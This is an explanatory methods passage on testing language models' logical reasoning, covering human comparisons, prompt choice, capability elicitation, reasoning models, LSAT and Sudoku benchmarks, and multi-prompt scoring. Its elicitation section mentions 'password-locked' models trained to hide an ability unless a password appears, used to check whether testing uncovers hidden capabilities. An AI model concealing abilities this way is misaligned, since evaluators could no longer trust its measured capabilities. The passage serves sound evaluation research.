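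### Comparisons with people

Researchers who fix the prompt to compare a model fairly with people may still run an unfair test, because the people often get help that isn't in the prompt.

The best-known dispute concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." The inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) concluded from the harder sentences of this type that language models lacked an ability that people have. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been tested zero-shot. When he added a few examples to the prompt to make up for this,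 the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

The participants had been given a lesson in the task, so even if the examples gave the models one too, the original comparison can't show that people have an ability that models lack.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and four models the same test items, without helping either group. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each person answered a single item, with no practice or feedback. Some items had a misleading instruction, such as a question about whether the two sentences have the same meaning. People answered the question they were asked, but the models other than GPT-4 often still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first.

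Other items had an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction. When that sentence was a remark about Middle English, people were right 79 percent of the time and the models between 67 and 83 percent. People's success weakens the argument, made in earlier work, that models' success with such prompts is a sign that they don't understand instructions the way people do.

Webson and colleagues still agree with Lampinen that a few examples are probably the better way to find out what a model can do. Zero-shot conditions are artificial for people, who usually get practice trials in experiments, and a model may not be able to tell what kind of continuation the researcher wants. But a good score after examples may reflect what the examples taught, for a person as well as for a model. In a small pilot study, a participant was asked whether one sentence paraphrased another, but the feedback was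 based on whether the second sentence followed from the first. The participant soon worked out the real task and ignored the instruction.

In a test of deduction, it is defensible to give practice to both groups or to neither. The test compares their ability once they know the task if both have practised, and how they handle an unfamiliar task if neither has. Readers can check the methods section for training trials, feedback and attention checks, then see whether the model's prompt contains anything equivalent.

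Small differences in the question matter too. Dentella and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models strongly tended to call sentences grammatical, whether or not they were. The models had written open-ended replies, while people pressed one of two keys. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the exact prompt that people had seen. The tendency disappeared in three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, but the two older models stayed near chance.

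Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that using different standards for people and models overestimates the models. This is a fair criticism of another part of the analysis, where Hu and colleagues checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart. People had judged one sentence at a time, a different and possibly harder task. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the results with the human prompt.

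Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, deliberately used the same format for 41 open-weight models, then checked how much this had lowered their scores. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The last sentence is "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model is right if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions, David is there when the wine is moved, so "fridge" is right. The best models scored 74.5 percent, while people completing the same kind of sentence scored 82.7 percent.

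Sentence completion might put chat models at a disadvantage, since their training prepares them to answer questions. The team therefore retested the 21 instruction-tuned models with a question in each model's own chat format. Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 percent, but the best models didn't improve. This is good evidence that the sentence format wasn't the reason the models scored below people. People could stop and think before they answered, but the retest doesn't show how the models would do with a chain of thought, because the team again took each answer from the probability of the next word.

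Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, went further in matching the conditions. They converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format from which a program can generate both the web page that people see and the prompt for a model. The best of 50 models accounted for 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers to the text experiments. By comparison, the answers of one half of the participants accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in the other half's.

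To see whether the conversion had caused the gap, the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new answers accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so conversion errors probably explain only a small part of the gap. But every model got the same prompts in its default configuration, so the study can't show how much closer a different prompt would have brought the models to the original answers.

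### Spontaneous judgements and simulated participants

Some researchers want to know what a model concludes when nobody tells it to be careful. For example, they might measure how often a model accepts the earlier argument that roses are flowers because both need water. Telling the model to check the argument's form would probably reduce the errors, but the experiment would then measure how well that instruction works.

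*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) gives an early example. GPT-3 tended to give quick, wrong answers to trick questions like those psychologists use to study intuition. It did so less often when the prompt encouraged reflection or offered multiple-choice answers, and solved examples reduced the tendency most. These changes would improve a tool for solving logic problems, but in a study of intuitive errors they remove some of the errors the researcher wants to observe.

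The same applies when models stand in for human participants, for instance to test a survey before paying people to take it. A model that never accepts the invalid conclusion about Mary's ace reasons better than most people, so it is a poor substitute for them.

Asking for reasoning can make simulated people more realistic. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models to simulate experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. A simple chain-of-thought prompt often brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones, mainly by correcting the average. It did less to reproduce the variation between people, and in some experiments it moved the average the wrong way. The paper suggests that deliberation can weaken the framing effects and random variation found in human decisions.

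Two studies of simulated users found that turning on a model's reasoning had little effect. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 was only slightly better at predicting where people click first on a web page with reasoning on, and the main differences from real users remained. *OmniSimulator* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without their built-in thinking and found no consistent gain from it. Neither study tested logic, but both are evidence against assuming that more reasoning makes a model more like a person.

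Tuning a prompt until its answers resemble human data is also risky. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated answers to two psychological questionnaires with 252 combinations of settings that varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and the number of questions in it. Combinations whose answers matched human data well on one measure often matched it badly on another. Cummins then repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative combinations, and the correlation between the human and simulated results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

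With that much variation, researchers who choose the settings after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion about how human-like a model is. A fixed prompt prevents this only if they fixed it beforehand. Results from a single unexplained configuration are much weaker evidence than results that follow a dated plan or cover a range of reasonable settings.

### Preregistration, new problems and users' own prompts

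In a preregistered study, the researchers publish their prompt and analysis before collecting the results. This rules out the false gains that come from picking the winner on the test, but it doesn't make the prompt a good one. Suppose that the true accuracies of reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of twenty would then be about

$$1.87 \times 4 \approx 7.5$$

points above the average, and a prompt chosen without testing would fall short of it by that much on average. The results can't show how large the shortfall is in a particular study.

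Comparisons between models have a similar problem. If the prompt's effect on one model is independent of its effect on the other, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$$

points from the choice of prompt alone. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this, though adding prompts would. In practice, a good prompt for one model is often fairly good for the other, which makes the figure smaller. A preregistered lead of 2 or 3 points with one prompt is still weak evidence that one model reasons better in general.

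Some tests can run only once, because each run is expensive or because the questions become public afterwards. One run can give a fair estimate of average accuracy over several hundred questions, but not of how reliably the model answers any one of them. A report can therefore mislead if it presents a single failure as typical.

Researchers can't tune a prompt on a new problem because nobody knows the answer yet, and older problems with known answers may call for different reasoning. If the model writes a proof and someone checks every step, the success counts whatever the prompt was, but a failure with a single prompt is less informative because another prompt might have worked. Readers therefore need to know who checked the solution and how many attempts the researchers made, including unpublished ones.

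In a product, the users write the prompts, so the best prompt's accuracy is less relevant than the accuracy people actually get. Suppose that 60 percent of requests are bare questions, which the model answers correctly 70 percent of the time, and that the rest ask for reasoning and get 85 percent accuracy. The overall figure is

$$0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 85 = 76 \text{ percent}.$$

A 90 percent score on a test with a tuned prompt would overstate how well the product handles logic for its users, while a test that forces direct answers would understate it. Readers can tell which applies only if they know whether the test prompts came from real users or from the developer.

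Users who keep trying are a different case. If each of five wordings has an independent 30 percent chance of producing a correct answer, at least one of them will succeed with probability

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

This helps only users who can recognize the correct answer, for example by running the code or checking the proof. The true figure is usually lower, because a model that fails a problem under one wording tends to fail it under the others. But it explains why average accuracy can seriously understate what a determined user can get from a model, which matters a great deal if the task is dangerous.

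### Tests of what a model can do

Suppose a model wrongly answers "cannot be determined" to Smullyan's shorter puzzle when told to give only the answer. If it answers "knave" with a valid argument when asked for its reasoning, it was able to solve the puzzle all along. A failure with a poor prompt therefore gives almost no information about what the model can do.

Millière and Rathkopf explain this with a distinction that psychologists apply to people. Performance is how well a system does on a test, and competence is what it could do under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes, which may come from memory or shortcuts, but accept its failures too easily. A model can fail because of something the test wasn't meant to measure, such as an awkward question format or too little room for reasoning.

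One of their cases is a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, for instance, MNO should change to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, saw accuracy fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as Python. Letting the models count with a program tests that reply directly, because if they still failed, trouble with counting would no longer be a good explanation.

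Such obstacles also distort comparisons between models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that a more demanding test format hid the abilities of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. A fixed prompt can therefore make a small model look further behind larger ones than it is. HELM's prompt may have had this effect on Qwen3 4B.

This line of argument can go too far, since someone can always blame the prompt for a failure. It is only useful if it names an obstacle that the experimenter can remove. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, turned this into a procedure in its 2024 guidelines. The testers give the model suitable tools and at least the chance to write a chain of thought. They improve the setup on a set of development tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and sort the remaining failures into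 three groups:

| Type of failure | Example | What the testers do on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it if a good attempt on the development tasks didn't carry over |

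The guidelines count trouble with logic as a real failure only when the model has to do the logic itself. Attempting it without code when code would work is a tradeoff. An error on a knights-and-knaves puzzle, for example, would count as a tradeoff if the model could have written a program to try all eight assignments, and as a real failure if it had no way to run code. Someone who wants to know how well the model itself deduces should withhold code tools and report having done so.

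Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that refused a task might have got it wrong anyway. METR accepts that risk because its tests are meant to show what a model could do after moderate further work, and missing a dangerous ability would be worse than overstating one. For a study of logical errors, rerunning the question is better. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and at the time it had not confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as described.

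The guidelines include warning signs that the setup may be at fault, such as a model often failing easy tasks or its scores on one task jumping between, say, 0 and 9 out of 10. Testers can also try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't uncover the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

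*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a similar checklist. It calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and safeguards against leaking test data. It also says testers should fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute. It also notes that malicious users differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources. A weak prompt can therefore be the right one for estimating what a novice could achieve, as long as nobody treats the result as the model's limit.

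There is no obvious point at which testers have tried hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that further improvement is always possible. It describes one conservative option, putting in more effort than a likely attacker would, as probably excessive, and leaves the question open. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to the amount of effort tried, which the report should state. The claim is better supported if different prompts, enough tokens and suitable tools all fail to help, especially if the model makes the same invalid inference each time.

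A separate measurement can sometimes show why a model left something out. *DistressBench* (2026) tested models' replies to people in crisis and examined those that lacked something they should have contained. When shown the relevant criterion, the models could usually tell a reply that met it from one that didn't, and failures to do so accounted for only 4.1 percent of the lost score. But recognizing a good reply didn't guarantee that they could write one. When given their own account of what was missing, they met the criterion only 53.2 percent of the time.

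The same check would work for logic. If a model misses a conclusion, the experimenter can show it that conclusion along with others that don't follow from the premises, and ask whether each one follows. A model that sorts them correctly can recognize the inference, though it may still be unable to find it unaided. If it can't sort them even when allowed to reason before answering, inability becomes a more likely explanation for the original failure.

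## Using a model trained to reason

An experimenter who can't improve the prompt may still be able to choose the model. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought without being asked, so it should lose less accuracy with a plain prompt than other models do.

### How the reasoning moved into the model

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gives a short history of the change. An early method called STaR had a model write chains of thought for questions with known answers, kept the chains that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. Current reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning instead. For each training question, the model writes several chains, a program checks their final answers, and the training makes the more successful chains more likely. In one common version, group relative policy optimization, chain $i$ gets the score

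$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of those rewards for the group. If two of eight chains are right, each of them scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that rewarding right answers was enough to train a model to backtrack, recheck earlier steps and try other approaches in its chain of thought. A tree-of-thought program produces much the same behavior by controlling the model from outside. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly train a model on long worked chains of thought first and then use reinforcement learning.

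This training uses far more known answers than a prompt search does, but the developer supplies them, so the user needs none. The training can also reward faulty logic, because a program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a chain that reaches the right answer by luck, such as one that assumes without proof that A is a knight in Smullyan's shorter puzzle.

Most of the checkable questions come from subjects such as mathematics, and the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites one study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over better than training on worked examples, and another in which the benefit was uneven and rarer tasks needed their own training data. A high score in competition mathematics is therefore only moderate evidence that a model will handle an unusual kind of logic problem.

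### Effort settings and models that always reason

Many developers let users choose an effort level. OpenAI offers up to seven, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A higher level generally leads to more reasoning, but at any level the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the setting also affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains.

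The amount of reasoning can therefore vary within the same effort level. Anthropic warns that Claude may answer a simple factual question without thinking, even when thinking is on. An experiment that compares "high effort" with "low effort" should record how many tokens each reply used, because some replies in both groups may be direct answers.

Users can no longer turn reasoning off on several leading models. The table shows the situation in late 2026, based on documentation from the developers and two hosting companies, Tinfoil and T-Systems.

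| Developer | Always reason | Can still answer without reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Others | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Small 4 |

"Always" is a loose description for the Claude models, because they can still skip the reasoning on an easy request, though users can't force them to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls between the two columns. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that users can turn off its thinking at the start of a reply, but only with a setting that leaves thinking between tool calls available.

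### Whether to ask for step-by-step thinking

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling a reasoning model to "think step by step". The instruction is unnecessary because the model already reasons, and it can make the results worse. OpenAI wrote this for older models such as o3. Its current documentation recommends stating a clear goal, firm constraints and an exact output format without prescribing every step. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI makes an exception for tasks where the exact path matters.

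None of this advice comes with test results. The Wharton experiments described earlier fit it fairly well, but their questions tested science as much as logic.

### The LSAT study

Ku's study is a better test for logic. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools. Its logical reasoning questions ask, for instance, which unstated assumption an argument needs, and its other questions test reading comprehension. Ku gave eight reasoning models 77 questions from the April 2025 test, which postdates their training data, and 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Each model answered with three prompts:

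- The open prompt just asked for the answer.
- The structured prompt told the model that it was an expert LSAT instructor. It had to identify the premises and conclusion, rule out each wrong option with reasons, and confirm its choice.
- The letter-only prompt told the model to reply with one letter and nothing else.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the 1,037 questions.

| Model | Open | Structured | Letter only |
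|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Five of the six larger models scored about 97 to 99 percent with all three prompts, and Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions on the 2025 test correctly with the open prompt. Someone who had to use a fixed prompt for this test would have lost almost no accuracy.

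The letter-only instruction restricted only the visible reply, and the models still produced their usual reasoning before it, so the result doesn't show that they can do without reasoning. For such models, a requested baseline of the kind that Ariel and colleagues studied is no longer a direct answer, because a one-letter reply can follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. Counting long replies doesn't detect this reasoning.

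To test the reasoning itself, Ku turned off the thinking phase in the two models that allowed it:

| Model | 77 questions, thinking on | 77 questions, thinking off | 1,037 questions, thinking on | 1,037 questions, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 97.9 | 95.4 |

The largest loss, nearly 8 points for Claude Opus 4, comes from only six questions. The losses of 2.5 and 3.4 points on the larger set are more reliable. They look small because the models were already close to 100 percent accuracy. Thinking removed about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and just over half of Claude's. For Claude, almost all the benefit was in logical reasoning, where accuracy rose 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 in reading comprehension.

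These figures may understate how much written reasoning helps. Ku compares the thinking-off runs with the open-prompt results, and if both used the same prompt, the models could still write out steps in the visible reply with thinking off. The GPT-5 runs are also somewhat doubtful, because Ku reports setting the effort to "none", which no model before GPT-5.1 supports, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*.

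Ku also tried a vote over five replies and concluded that it helped the large models little, because they repeated the same wrong answers. The larger test only partly supports this. The vote corrected 18 of the roughly 28 answers that GPT-5 had got wrong in its first reply and made no correct answer wrong, raising accuracy from 97.3 to 99.0 percent. But GPT-5 had scored 98.8 percent with a single reply in the prompt experiment, so the first replies in the voting experiment may have been unusually poor.

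The two smallest models show that writing a long chain is not enough reason to choose a model. Their developers trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a process called distillation, and they produce chains in the same format. On one question, the argument works only if certain playing cards were made of paper and so count as paper currency. DeepSeek-R1 identified that assumption, while the 7B model chose an irrelevant one about when playing cards became available in Massachusetts. Both distilled models scored below 64 percent on the larger set with every prompt. They are about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, so distillation may not be the main reason for the gap.

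In a small pilot, Ku trained a second copy of the 7B model to score chains. Each training chain received up to two points for each of the five options, one for judging the option correctly and one for giving the same reason as the official explanation. Choosing the highest-scoring of five chains solved 49 of the 77 questions, compared with 43 for a vote and 40 for the first chain alone. The six-question lead over the vote could be luck, but scoring the reasons does address the weakness of rewarding only final answers.

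The study is limited evidence about logical errors. Ku scored the main experiments by the answer letter the model chose, so a right answer could follow faulty reasoning. Nearly perfect scores on five-option questions also don't show how well a model handles deductions that take hundreds of steps.

### Logic puzzles in late 2026

Reasoning models still often fail on harder puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9×9 Sudokus that require long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, the team ran three newer models on 50 of these puzzles at high effort, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle.

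| Model | Solved | Stopped by the token limit or a service error | Other failures | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6 | 10 | 28,336 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 50,794 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 11 | 17 | 18,797 |

The third column mostly counts runs that reached the token limit for Claude, which did so 14 times, and failed calls for the two GPT models. None of these are evidence of an invalid step. The fourth column contains the logical errors. At least 19 of its 36 failures were completed grids that broke a row, column or box rule, such as two 7s in one row, so the model missed a contradiction in its own answer. GPT-6.1 Sol produced 12 of them.

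The same models had little trouble with Snowflake Sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 6 on a pattern of joined hexagons. Each hexagon, and each ring of six cells around a point where three hexagons meet, must contain every digit once. Davis and colleagues kept only puzzles for which the simplest Sudoku rules aren't enough, so a basic solver has to guess at least once and work out what follows. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 50, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 48, usually with fewer than 4,000 tokens. These models can evidently examine cases without difficulty when the puzzle is fairly small.

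In a third test, finding the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, no model solved more than 26 percent of the mazes, often because the path was too long. Each model also returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. A checker that reports only "solved" or "not solved" can't distinguish these copying errors from bad routes.

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles that people had written for one another on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, including riddles, ciphers and wordplay. GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 74.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1. Logical deduction was the easiest or second-easiest of the common categories for six of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.1 percent on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.0, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 68.4. The category has just 20 puzzles,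 so one puzzle is worth at least 5 points and the order of the models in this category means little.

There were 17 puzzles that no model solved, and none of them has the logical-deduction tag. Many of them hide information in a story, a cipher or a cryptic clue, so the difficulty may be finding the premises rather than drawing conclusions from them.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how leaving out unfinished runs affects a model's accuracy on a test. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each exceeded the ten-minute limit on 20 puzzles. Rerunning some of those puzzles and including the results lowered Kimi's accuracy from 65.0 to 62.9 percent and Grok's from 55.0 to 50.6 percent. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so leaving those out makes a slow model look better.

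Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 Sudoku puzzles (54 percent), or 75 percent of the 36 that didn't hit the token limit. Its accuracy with a larger budget is probably between those figures, since it might solve some of the other 14. A report should give the numbers solved, wrong and unfinished, along with the limits.

### What a prompt can still change

A prompt still determines what problem the model is trying to solve. In the contradiction tests described earlier, nobody had told the models what to answer when premises conflict, and more reasoning can't supply a missing instruction. For knights and knaves, a suitable prompt for a reasoning model might be:

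> [The rules and the statements.] For each person, answer "knight" or "knave" only if that is the person's type in every assignment that fits the statements. Otherwise answer "cannot be determined". Give one line per person.

This prompt defines a correct answer and leaves the method to the model. It fits OpenAI's advice to state the task, the constraints and the output format. For longer tasks, OpenAI also recommends telling the model what counts as finished and how to verify the result.

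A prompt has less control over a model's reasoning than over its final reply. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 questions with instructions such as using only French or ending with a fixed phrase, and applied each instruction either to the reasoning or to the reply. On average across six open models, the replies followed the instruction 57.3 percent of the time and the reasoning only 15.6 percent. Even Qwen3-235B, which scored highest on replies at 78.7 percent, followed the instruction in its reasoning only 25.0 percent of the time.

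The results varied a lot with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote its reasoning in capital letters or in JSON. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at a length that 20 percent of each model's chains would meet without any instruction, so a score of about 20 percent would mean that the instruction had no effect. The models also followed instructions less often on question sources where they were less accurate. Further training on suitable examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11 to 27 percent.

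These models are a year old, and all the instructions concern language, format or length. An instruction such as "consider both possibilities for each speaker" might work better because it helps with the problem. Still, anyone who adds one should read a few chains to see whether the model followed it, and compare accuracy with and without it. If the developer hides the chains, only the accuracy comparison is possible.

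A high enough token limit is at least as important as the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's limit covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply, so a model can reach it before writing any visible text. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens when first using these models. In the Sudoku runs, two of the three models used more than that on average, so the recommendation is too low for the hardest puzzles.

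### Logic without written steps

Strong models can now solve many logic questions with little or no written reasoning. With thinking off, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 got about 95 percent of the LSAT questions right, although they may have written some steps in their replies. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. It also found that written reasoning still gives much better results than none in mathematics, science and programming.

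If a model writes "A is a knight, so C is a knave" in the full knights-and-knaves puzzle, it may therefore have worked out B's type without writing it down. The chain still has a gap, but the gap is only weak evidence that the model guessed.

Long deductions without written steps are another matter. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 1,000 Sudokus to give the completed grid immediately. They trained separate versions for grids with different numbers of randomly placed blanks:

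| Blank cells | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 84.1 |
| 16 | 55.9 |
| 32 | 8.7 |
| Original hard puzzles, about 56 | 0.0 |

A larger model would probably do better, but the decline is what the theory of transformers described earlier predicts.

The solver the paper is named after is about a thousandth the size of that language model and writes no words. After training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, it solved 99.988 percent of 422,786 Sudokus. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and repeatedly runs the network to eliminate some. When it gets stuck, it guesses a digit, and if it detects a contradiction, it starts the puzzle again. Each elimination step passes the data through the same layers 16 times. In a shorter training run, using one pass instead of 16 lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 48 percent.

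So logic doesn't always need a written chain. A large model may be able to work through a short argument within its layers. A long argument needs repeated computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, which doesn't have to be text. Ordinary language models keep most of their intermediate results in the text they generate, so written steps still matter for them on long problems. The Sudoku solver isn't a general substitute for these models because it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

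### When a reasoning model is not an option

Switching models doesn't help if the original model is the object of study. A researcher who wants to know how often GPT-4o accepts invalid syllogisms can't find out by testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers studying direct answers also can't use the flagship models that always reason. They have to use older or smaller models, which may make different errors.

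Cost and delay can also rule out a reasoning model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $1.02 per Sudoku in the October runs, so five attempts at each of 1,000 puzzles would cost about $5,100. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 19 cents per puzzle but solved fewer. Some calls to the two GPT models ran for up to 52 minutes before failing. For uses such as voice assistants, where even a few seconds matter, OpenAI suggests low reasoning effort, or none on models that allow it.

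A hidden chain is a problem when someone has to inspect the reasoning. OpenAI releases only a summary of the raw reasoning, which can leave out the invalid step. In Ku's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries, while the five open models showed their full chains. To establish that a conclusion follows, the user can ask any of these models for a complete proof in the visible reply and check it, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. An open model is the better choice for learning how the model reached its answer, although even a full chain can omit what influenced the answer.

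## Reducing errors without tuning the prompt

An experimenter who can't switch to a reasoning model has five main options. None requires searching for the best wording, but most change what the experiment measures. The table lists them roughly from smallest change to largest.

| Option | What it needs | Settings that usually permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reasoning instruction | One sentence, chosen before any results | Preregistered tests, new problems, capability tests, and benchmarks that give every model the same sentence |
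| Several wordings, reported together | Extra runs | Nearly all, unless the rules prescribe one exact wording |
| Prompts that the model writes for itself | Extra tokens, and sometimes a few questions without answers | Preregistered tests, new problems, capability tests |
| Different decoding | Access to token probabilities | Products, capability tests, and benchmarks that fix the wording but not the decoding |
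| Outside logic solver | A translation prompt and a program | Products, new problems, and capability tests that allow tools |

A study of spontaneous judgements can use only the second option, because the others would remove some of the errors being studied. If a study compares the model with people, the people need help equivalent to any the model receives. Most of these options can also include a vote over several chains of thought, if the budget allows.

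### A generic instruction chosen in advance

The experimenter picks a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" before running the model on any test question, and keeps it whatever the results. A dated plan is enough to prove this. Kojima and colleagues found that this sentence scored best of 16 prompts on an arithmetic test, so it is partly tuned. But no answers from the new test influenced the choice, so the choice can't create a false gain on that test.

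Simply asking the model to reason often gives most of the improvement that searching for a better prompt would. On the benchmarks from HELM, this did almost as well as automatic prompt optimizers.

The gains on logic are less certain. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo on two logic tasks from BIG-Bench. A generic instruction raised accuracy from 30.0 to 35.2 percent on working out the order of five objects from clues, and from 53.6 to 55.6 percent on deciding whether an argument is valid. Guessing would score about 50 percent on the second task, so the model was poor at it with or without the instruction. These gains may understate the value of written reasoning, because the baseline prompt contained only the problem and the model could still write out steps.

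An instruction can also be specific to the task without being tuned. Anyone who understands knights-and-knaves puzzles could write "Consider both possibilities for each speaker" before seeing any of the model's replies. Adding the same sentence after reading the model's mistakes on the test questions would be tuning.

### Several wordings reported together

Suppose an experimenter fixes five wordings in advance, and the model scores 71, 74, 66, 73 and 71 percent, for a mean of 71. If a rival model averages 70, a report with only the second wording would show the first model 4 points ahead, while a report with only the third would show it 4 points behind. A report with only the first wording would match the mean, but readers would not know that another reasonable wording had scored 66.

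The standard deviation of the five scores is about 3.1 points. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the differences may be due to chance rather than the wording. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions, because all five wordings were tested on the same ones. The report should give all five scores, their mean and the number of questions.

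This option makes the measurement depend less on one choice of words, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. It therefore suits even studies of spontaneous errors, provided that none of the wordings encourages reflection.

Running many wordings on every question soon becomes expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a cheaper method called PromptEval. It runs a small share of the possible pairs of wording and question, then estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that wording $i$ leads to a correct answer on question $j$ with probability

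$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how good the wording is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Psychologists use the same model for exams, with people in place of wordings.

With 100 wordings and 200 questions, a full test would take 20,000 replies. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the spread of scores over 100 wordings on MMLU with about as many replies as it takes to run two wordings in full, which here would be 400. That would leave only four questions per wording. The method also takes account of how hard those questions were with the other wordings, because an average of four answers is almost useless on its own. Versions that use information about each wording's text did even better.

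The result is a distribution of scores. The paper suggests reading its median as typical performance, its 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and its 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. The low end matters particularly for products whose users write the prompts. Estimating the median takes few replies, but estimating the two extremes takes more.

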